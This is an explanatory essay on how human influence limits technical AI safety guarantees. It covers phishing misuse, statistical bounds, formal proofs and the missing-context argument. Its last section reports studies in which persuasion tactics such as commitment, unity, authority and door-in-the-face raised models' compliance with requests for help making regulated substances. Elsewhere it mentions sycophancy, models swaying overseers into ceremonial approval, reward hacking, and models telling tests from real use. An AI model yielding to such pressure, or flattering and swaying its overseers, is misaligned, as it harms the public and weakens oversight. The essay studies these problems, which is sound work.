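# AI safety as a social and a technical problem: how human influence affects technical guarantees

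## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of its technical work tries to show that a model, the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT, will stay within set limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case in which staying within such limits was not enough. A group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks had ChatGPT write short, formally polite emails from supposed academics and conference organisers. The company's models refused openly malicious requests, but they wrote these emails, apparently for phishing, a type of fraud in which a message gets the reader to open a harmful link or give up a password.

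Suppose the model had passed every refusal test beforehand. The tests would have shown that it refuses requests that look harmful, and that finding would still hold, because the emails did not look harmful. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical in form, so the content alone generally does not reveal the intention. These emails were dangerous because of who sent them and what the sender meant to do next.

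The case is easy to overstate. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given the group abilities it lacked before, so the uplift (how much better a person does a task with a model than with the tools they already had) was mostly speed and better wording. The company also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. Still, the case raises a clear question: once people are involved, how much can anyone learn about safety from a result about a model?

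### Models and their safeguards

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers don't write the rules for this by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, they first feed a model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which will continue a scam letter about as readily as a recipe.

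Developers then train the base model further on chosen examples and have people judge its answers. Training rewards the answers people prefer and penalises the others, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. What the judges approve of and what they fail to notice therefore both shape the model before any customer uses it.

Much of this work aims at alignment. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and distinguishes it from AI security, the protection of those systems against outside attack. Neither definition covers the person who receives the email. A model could be well aligned and secure in these senses and still write that email, because its designers intend it to help people write polite emails.

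A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harm. The best-known safeguards are trained refusals, for which developers collect harmful requests and train the model to decline them. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, since a refusal is a continuation like any other, to which the model assigns a high probability. An external filter is a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as harmful. The filter is part of the system, not the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

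Human review, company rules and law are safeguards too. OpenAI looked for patterns in how the phishing group's accounts behaved over time, then banned the accounts. Such patterns give an investigator much more evidence than a single request does, but they don't always reveal the whole scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a later report with the same title, notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages.

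### Three kinds of guarantee

A technical safety guarantee is a proof, a statistical bound or a test result that supports the claim that a model or program stays within stated limits under stated assumptions. People often use "safe" for all three, but these guarantees differ a good deal in strength.

Proof is the strongest kind of technical guarantee. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert as an early large success, a realistic C compiler whose correctness researchers proved, with a computer checking the proof. Such a proof covers every program within its scope, including those that nobody thought to test. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down, so CompCert will correctly translate a virus. For a language model, the hard part is defining the property to prove, because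 "harmless email" has no agreed formal definition.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on the probability of a bad output, stated with a given level of confidence. Here $p$ is the probability that a model's reply to a given request is harmful. Computing $p$ exactly would require checking all $|V|^L$ possible replies, where $V$ is the set of tokens and $L$ is the length of the reply. With 100,000 tokens and replies 100 tokens long, that is $10^{500}$ replies, so researchers use a sample instead. If they draw $n$ replies and none is harmful, the standard method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) puts $p$ between 0 and $1 - 0.005^{1/n}$ with 99% confidence. For $n = 1{,}000$, the upper limit is about 0.53%, which would still allow about 5,000 harmful replies if the model answered the same request a million times.

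The lower limit is also a problem because it stays at zero until sampling turns up a harmful reply, so it gives little information about a model that rarely misbehaves. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore steers generation towards harmful replies, in a way that keeps the bound valid, and gets a more informative lower limit. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper limit $\hat{r}$ on risk, such that the true risk exceeds $\hat{r}$ with probability at most a chosen $\delta$. Upper limits of this sort generally assume that future requests resemble the sampled ones, but someone searching for a request that produces a harmful reply does not pick requests at random.

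Test results are the weakest kind of technical guarantee and by far the most common. Heiding and Lermen gave each of six leading models 40 requests for scam messages. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request. These results are useful, but they don't give the probability that a model will comply with a forty-first request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes test results even less reliable as predictors.

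Harm can occur even when each of these guarantees holds and the mathematics behind it is sound. Vint Cerf, a Google vice president, gives a parallel from the internet in *On the Difference between Security and Safety*. An email can travel over a properly encrypted channel and still be a scam, because encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't make its content safe. Cerf concludes that safety often requires the potential victim to stop and think.

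### Sociotechnical systems

Researchers use the term sociotechnical system to discuss the victim and the encryption together. It means a technology and the people, organisations and rules through which it acts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the parts for AI as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. In the phishing case, these would include the model, its filters, OpenAI's investigators, the sender, the recipient, and the employer, who may have trained the recipient to check links.

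The word "sociotechnical" comes from research at a large British coal mine after the Second World War, which Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. The mine's owner had brought in machinery that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and traced the trouble to the loss of small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of its own coal. The machines worked, but they did not fit the way the miners organised their work. Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents now often use "sociotechnical" without defining it, and they insist that sociotechnical analysis complements technical analysis and does not replace it.

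Dobbe, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to a whole system and can't be found by examining its parts separately. A traffic jam is a simple example, because inspecting a single car would not reveal one. For AI, the system includes the deployment context, which covers who uses a model, for what purpose, with which tools and under which rules.

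### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the communication between the people and the models in such a system is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness in their judgment rather than by giving good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny.

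Some cases are manipulation under any definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its targets. The scammers promised guaranteed returns, told people to keep the conversation secret, and urged them to act before an invented bonus expired.

The surgeon's case is harder to judge. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who thinks the operation is the best choice, and therefore gives the first figure, has told the truth but may still have manipulated the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a common defence: the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, so some influence is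 unavoidable. The reply is that even if people cannot avoid doing something by accident, that does not excuse doing it on purpose. Passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but they still may not deliberately bump a rival out of the door. Philosophers have not settled whether the surgeon manipulates the patient, and some doubt that manipulation has a definition.

Manipulation by AI is difficult to measure in practice. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and counted how often a model used manipulative cues. They also measured whether people changed their minds, but called this "persuasive efficacy" because the change might have come from fair arguments or unfair ones. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people. At least in these experiments, then, counting manipulative cues was a poor way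 to estimate the model's effect on people.

Several philosophical accounts also define manipulation by the manipulator's intent, which is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids that question.

### Four routes of influence

A user can influence a model by arguing, pleading or misstating their purpose until it complies. The useful measure of this influence is susceptibility, which is how much more often the model complies in these cases than when given a matched neutral request. Human judges also influence the model, more slowly, during training, because their approval determines which answers it learns to give.

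Models influence people in turn. Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which probably made them more careful than usual. The study also didn't compare these emails with ones written by human fraudsters, so it shows that AI-written phishing emails can work, but not whether they work better. Even without an attacker, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can mislead someone who only wanted an honest answer.

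Models can influence their overseers, the people who judge, approve or can stop what an AI system does. This influence should be considered separately because overseers are also a safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites research showing that people often accept AI recommendations too readily, especially when the text is fluent or checking it takes effort. A reviewer may approve nearly everything unchanged because the model is very good or because the review has become what the paper calls "ceremonial", and the approval rate alone can't show which.

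Finally, organisations affect the safeguards themselves. A company decides how strict a filter is, how many minutes a reviewer gets per case, and whether a worrying test result delays a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

The routes can also reinforce each other. Judges who reward agreeable answers may produce a model whose answers reassure its reviewers. A manager who sees a high approval rate may then cut review time, and no single test of the model would detect this chain of effects.

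### The thesis in three strengths

The claim that human influence undermines technical guarantees comes in versions that people often run together.

The weak form of the claim is that people can misuse or misjudge a well-behaved model. Documented cases, such as the phishing emails, are enough to establish this, and few people deny it. How often it happens and how much damage it does are still open questions, and answering them requires incident counts and experiments with a proper comparison group.

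The moderate form of the claim is that no guarantee about a model alone implies safety in use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend a version of it, mainly for misuse and with a few exceptions. Because the claim is about implication, one clear counterexample is enough to refute any particular inference from "the model passed" to "the product is safe". The claim is still compatible with model-level work doing a great deal of good. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Deciding between the two positions requires looking at particular harms and seeing how much of the risk a guarantee removes.

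The strong form of the claim is that the social part comes first and that technical work without it is misdirected. Chen and Metcalf quote Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 statement that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues come close to this position in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), where they write that many current approaches confuse safety with better functionality and push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. But they also call good results on benchmarks and robustness tests necessary, which is the moderate claim.

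The strong form is a claim about priorities, so it needs a different kind of evidence. It requires comparing how much the same effort achieves when put into the model with how much it achieves when put into reviewers, mail scanners or company incentives. Even a long list of frauds that got past a model's refusals can't provide this comparison, because it leaves out the frauds that the refusals stopped.

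## Whether safety can be a property of the model alone

Every technical safety guarantee has conditions, most of which concern the world outside the model. A test result applies to real use if people ask for roughly what the testers asked for, and a proof is useful if someone chose the right property to prove. How far safety can be a property of the model alone therefore depends on how much a guarantee weakens when its conditions fail, which researchers can sometimes calculate.

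### When real use differs from the tests

Let $D$ be the distribution of requests in a test, meaning how often each request comes up, and let $D'$ be the distribution in real use. Suppose the model breaks its rules on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests drawn from $D$. To extend this bound to $D'$, we need a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. A standard one is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of requests, between a set's share of the test and its share of real use. If bank accounts come up in 2% of test requests and 7% of real ones, and no other set of requests has a bigger gap, the distance is 0.05.

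The requests on which the model breaks its rules are also a set, so their share can't grow by more than the distance. This gives the bound

$$\text{violation rate on } D' \;\le\; \varepsilon + d_{TV}(D, D').$$

If the model answers the same request differently on different occasions, the same argument works for pairs of requests and replies.

If the violation rate in testing is 0.001 and the distance between test and use is 0.05, the rate in use could be as high as 0.051. That allows 51,000 violations in a million requests, where the test alone suggested at most 1,000. Nearly all of the 0.051 comes from the mismatch between test and use, so making the model ten times better on the test would lower the limit only to 0.0501.

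The model reaches this worst case only if it fails on all of the extra 5% of requests. The distance also includes differences that don't affect how well the model behaves. If the testers write in English and half of the users write in Spanish, the distance is at least 0.5 and the bound is nearly useless, even if the model behaves equally well in both languages. A large distance means that the test gives little information about real use, but it is not evidence of danger.

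A tighter bound is possible when the test included every request that users will send. If no request is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most $k\varepsilon$, because each failing request counts for at most $k$ times as much. With $k = 3$, the limit in the example is 0.003. But someone trying to get round a model's rules writes requests that the test never contained, and then no finite $k$ exists. If they send only such requests, the total variation distance is 1, and the other bound doesn't rule out any violation rate.

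Developers also can't measure $D'$ before anyone has used the model, which causes problems even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that covers a whole run of the model, and then restored limited access. OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. For example, if each action independently has a 0.001 chance of breaking a rule, a run of 500 actions has about a 39% chance of including at least one violation.

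The bounds also assume that the thing in use is the thing that the testers tested. In practice, testers rarely test a bare model. *AI as systems not just models* argues that the score a developer reports for a model $m$ is roughly the best score among the systems $s$ that people could build on it:

$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s).$$

The same is true of tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers look for a set-up that brings out the model's worst behaviour, but they can only report the worst they found. If a customer later connects the model to a new tool, those tests don't cover the resulting system.

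An outside evaluator may not know whether a company is serving the same model it submitted for testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a way to check. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, which takes about 72 times the normal computation per graphics processor. An evaluator could use this proof to confirm which model wrote an email, but not whether the email was part of a fraud.

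### Guarantees that cover every input

A worst-case guarantee avoids the problem of changing distributions because it covers every request in some set, however often people send each one. If the model never breaks the rule on any request in the set, its violation rate is zero on every distribution over that set, including one an attacker chooses.

People still have to choose the rule that a model is guaranteed to follow. Suppose a developer proved that a model never states a falsehood. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading framing afterwards. The guarantee would hold, because it covers only false statements, but it wouldn't prevent harm from true statements used to mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

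A more careful definition might fix that case, but it can't fix every case, because harm often depends on the context as well as the text. If the same text $y$ is harmless in context $c_1$ and harmful in context $c_2$, no rule about text alone can separate the two. The developer can either forbid $y$, which blocks the harmless use, or allow it, which also allows the harmful use.

Traditional safety engineers fix the context before they assess a system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for a stated road layout, speed limit and range of weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Researchers working on large language models mostly do "upstream" work, in which they study whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. Upstream work suits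 a model that a company sells for thousands of purposes, but it leaves the context unspecified.

### The missing-context argument

*AI safety is not a model property*, the 2024 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor defended the moderate thesis, turns this into an argument about models in general. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on who asked for it and what that person does with it. The model doesn't have this information, and an adversary can make sure it never gets it, so the model can't reliably decide which requests are safe to grant, however well its developers have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor even hold that nobody can meaningfully ask a safety question before specifying a context.

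Their main example is phishing, where the text again looks honest. An email about an urgent deadline is malicious because of its attachment or the web page it links to, and the person requesting it has no reason to show either to the model. So, they argue, the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

Suppose a model receives one million identical requests for such an email, 1,000 of them from scammers. It can grant them all and help the 1,000 scammers, or refuse them all and also turn away 999,000 honest users. If it refuses half at random, it stops about 500 scammers and blocks about 499,500 honest users, which is still 999 honest users for every scammer. Better training can't improve this ratio, because the requests are identical and give the model no way to tell scammers from honest users.

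Whether refusal is worthwhile then depends on how its cost compares with the fraud it prevents. If each refusal costs an honest user ten cents' worth of time, stopping one scammer costs $99.90. That would be worthwhile if stopping the scammer prevented more than $100 of fraud. It probably doesn't, since most phishing emails fail and a refused scammer can write the email by hand. A mail scanner is much better placed to catch phishing because it can examine the link. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output.

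They make some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the subject consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nude images, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff. The reasoning is the same as for emails, except that far fewer people have a pressing need for such images.

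The argument also covers non-malicious misuse, such as cheating on homework. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They agree that studying the model makes sense for mistaken legal or medical advice, because whether the advice is wrong doesn't depend on who reads it.

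### When it helps to change the model

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the May 2024 reply by Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, defends changing the model in some cases. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that aligning models is useless. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest and is mostly about how often the exceptions come up.

A model that can't judge every case correctly may still do more good by refusing than by complying, depending on how much harm the refusals prevent. In the email example, stopping one scammer meant turning away 999 honest users, which isn't worthwhile when the fraud usually fails. If the request were for a step in making a dangerous pathogen, the same 999 refusals might be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most questions of this kind are about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be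 *sure* of giving no help. But a developer can reduce a risk without being sure of removing it.

The model's abilities matter too, not just its willingness to use them. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly released models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, compared with existing tools. That estimate is now dated. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 trials, and Claude Mythos Preview in 181. The test left out the browser's other defences, so the figures overstate what an attacker would achieve against a real user. Still, the software and test were the same, so the difference came from the models, and a company can affect that risk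 by deciding which one to release.

A reader commenting on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* pointed out that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for rods exists. The rod's strength is a property of the rod, and engineers can measure it on a bench, but whether the rod is strong enough depends on the car. A model's tendency to refuse and its skill at hacking are like the rod's strength. They are worth measuring and improving, even though the measurements aren't enough to determine whether a product is safe.

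### How much context models have now

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about a model that receives one request and no other information. Many products now keep a memory of earlier conversations, and a model working as an agent may read a user's files and send the email itself. This weakens the premise that the model lacks the context.

In the million-email example, suppose that account history lets the system flag 90% of the scammers and 1% of the honest users. Refusing only the flagged requests stops 900 scammers and blocks 9,990 honest users. That is about 11 honest users for each scammer, compared with 999 if the system refused every request. But scammers can open new accounts. If the flag then catches only 10% of them, the system blocks about 100 honest users for each scammer it stops.

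Some evidence also suggests that capable models still lack context that matters. Mythos Preview rated the severity of flaws it had found in open-source software. Help Net Security reports that 14 of 27 ratings differed from later scores by maintainers and independent reviewers, and that 13 of those 14 were too high. In one case the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model had the source code but lacked information about how people set up and run the software. This is indirect evidence about misuse, but a model deciding whether to grant a request faces a similar difficulty, and the user may also be lying.

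An agent that builds a fake login page and also writes the email linking to it has both halves of the fraud in its context. In general, the more of an attack a model carries out, the more evidence of misuse it has. Attackers can respond by dividing the work between models, and OpenAI has seen some of them do this.

Much of the useful context comes from people and systems around the model. Investigators can study a whole account, as OpenAI's did with the phishing group, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that a real attack may already have revealed the user's intent. Companies also check who their users are. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a three-tier programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocking filters. The same request can then be treated differently depending on who sends it. This is good evidence that a product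 can have the missing context, but it does not make safety a property of the model, because the same model without the vetting would still lack that context.

### What a proof about software covers

The missing-context argument is much weaker for some kinds of ordinary software. A program that writes outside its own memory is faulty no matter who runs it or why. In such cases, a rule about the program alone comes close to describing the harm people care about, and proofs have made the most progress there.

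Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. A separate program, Rocq, then checked the proofs.

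A fuzz test samples inputs, much as a safety test samples requests, while a proof covers all the inputs in its scope. For example, one flaw the project found in an image decoder appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, conditions that a fuzz test would rarely create. When Claude found a flaw, it could repair the code and then prove the repaired version.

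The guarantees hold for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. As РБК-Украина notes, they cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a type of processor, inside a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Work is already extending beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the whole run of a program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor.

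A proof about code also depends on whatever that code runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and the agent then ran more than 105 million fuzz tests.

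The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes, computing this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at $2^{64}$. For $n = 2^{64} - 1$, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program then tried to write far more data than would fit. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger this error. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified.

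The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof concerns an abstract model of a machine. A real computer is a physical object, and whether it behaves like the model is an empirical question that no proof can settle. This is correct, and it also applies to bridges, whose designers calculate with idealised steel. The practical question is how large the gap between model and machine is. Proofs about compiled code shrink the gap because they don't rely on the compiler, but they still rely on the processor. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, making a similar point about hardware faults and user error. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests later found more flaws.

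The proof checker is a smaller worry. Lean has had bugs, but *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

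An Anthropic experiment shows why the specification also matters. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. When the model had to infer the rule, it found eight of the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21. The model could reason well enough to find every bug, but for 13 of them it needed to be told what the program was supposed to do.

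Models are getting better at supplying that piece. In a test that used a different method, code review, and again left out the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the newer models recognised many of the older bugs. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the count still rose from one to five. Source code contains many clues to its purpose, in names, comments and the way functions fit together. A request for an email contains far fewer clues to what the sender will do with the email, so it would be a mistake to expect the same progress there.

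Cheap proofs make the choice of specification more important. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. The verification experts June Andronick and Gerwin Klein have warned that if a model writes the specification too, developers may feel safer than they are.

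### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to extend proof from software to AI. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. In principle this answers the missing-context argument, because the world model includes the context and the specification can refer to actual harm instead of to text.

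For an assistant that writes emails, though, the world model would have to include people. One option is to allow for anything a person might do. The guarantee would then be very strong, but almost no useful system could meet it. Someone could misuse almost any output, so an email assistant could satisfy the guarantee only by writing nothing.

The alternative is to assign probabilities to what people do, but then the distribution-shift bound applies again. If the modelled and real behaviour are a distance of 0.05 apart, a proven risk of 0.001 could be 0.051 in reality. Errors can also build up over a conversation, so if the model of a person is off by up to 0.01 at each exchange, the distance can reach 0.2 after 20 exchanges. People also react to the system itself. A scammer who learns what the verifier assumed has a reason to do something else, and users may become less careful once they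 hear that a product is "guaranteed safe".

The approach looks much more promising where people play a small part and engineers understand the physics, as in the control software for a power station. Operators can still switch a controller off or feed it bad data, but the designers can list and restrict many of these actions.

Since 2024 the verifier has advanced faster than the rest of the proposal. Clark Barrett, one of its co-authors, now helps to run &Truth, a start-up that builds AI systems to verify software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports Barrett's view that the methods behind recent proofs in mathematics can also produce proofs about programs. Metz also notes that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use it. The software proofs of 2026 used a world model that covered only a processor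 and parts of an operating system. Engineers already had detailed descriptions of these, but no comparable description exists of the people who use an AI assistant.

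## How people talk models out of their rules

When an AI assistant refuses a request, some users ask again more politely, mention an expert who approves, or say that time is running out. If such wording makes a model more likely to comply, a refusal rate measured with plain requests will be higher than the rate in real use, even when users ask for the same thing.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) measured how large this effect is. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on the team, wrote *Influence*, a book that describes seven principles of persuasion that work on people. The team tried all seven on AI models.

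### Seven principles of influence

The experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, all with reasoning switched on, so they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. In every conversation, the user wanted help making a regulated substance. The researchers chose six substances from US government lists, each from a different category. They first piloted every candidate and chose only from those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

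For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, for a total of 126,000.

Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers had another language model score each reply as refusal, partial compliance (some materials but no key details such as quantities) or full compliance. Human raters checked a random 70 conversations, and their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73 (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). The published compliance rates include partial answers. The scale measured how specific a reply was, not whether the chemistry would work.

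Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the prompt relies on | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a smaller, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |
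| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | An expert or official is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time or opportunity is short | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the principles, because Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depended heavily on how each prompt worded its principle. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every row used the same models and substances. That spread is wider than the effect of any principle, so wording that nobody designed to be persuasive can evidently matter as much as persuasion.

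Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes one comparison for unity in which the two prompts differed only in the relationship between the person asking and the character the model was playing. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the control version 6% of the time and with the persuasive version 66% of the time.

The effect was larger in a pilot on an older model, GPT-4o mini. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that compliance rose from about 33% to 72% over 28,000 conversations. Half of the test involved getting the model to insult the user, a much milder offence than helping to make a drug. The model agreed to a harsher insult every time after first agreeing to a gentler one, but only 19% of the time when users asked for the harsher one directly. The rise in the main study was less than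 half as large, but the two studies used different models, requests and prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

### Asking for too much first

Cialdini also studied the door-in-the-face technique, which is not among the seven. Someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In his 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller one. Later studies have generally found a smaller but reliable effect.

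*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested this technique in August 2026 on nine models, some of them much more capable than those in the PNAS study. Each of the 60 small requests asked for an opinion about which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism, and the large version demanded a complete ranking, presented as objective fact.

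Claude Opus 5 granted 29.3% of the small requests when they came alone and 65.8% after it had refused the large one. Three other Anthropic models also complied more, by 14 to 26 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less, by 15.5 to 23 points, and the other two models showed no clear change. Haiku 4.5 had become more compliant under all seven of Cialdini's principles, so a model that gives in to one human tactic may be less likely to comply under another than when asked plainly.

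Jordan also varied what came before the small request. A harmless question and answer on the same topic lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Compliance was also lower after a refusal on an unrelated topic than after a refusal of the larger version, again on all nine. The concession itself therefore seems to raise compliance on every model. Model families differ in how they respond to having just refused something, and on some models that effect outweighs the concession's.

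None of this worked on the requests that matter most for safety. Jordan tested requests from public benchmarks that six of the models sometimes refused, and found no significant increase in compliance on any model. Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. What the user asked for mattered far more than the order of asking. Most of the refused benchmark requests were for something a person could use, such as instructions or code, while the 60 original questions asked only for an opinion. When Jordan rewrote 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time.

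### Why social pressure works on models

Meincke and colleagues don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most likely explanation is how models are trained. In the human writing used for pre-training, people often do what experts ask and return favours. A model has to learn these patterns to predict text well. Mentioning an expert in a prompt then makes a compliant response more likely, whether or not the model has anything like respect for experts.

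Training on human feedback favours answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. Cooperative people also bend to social pressure, and the model may learn this habit too.

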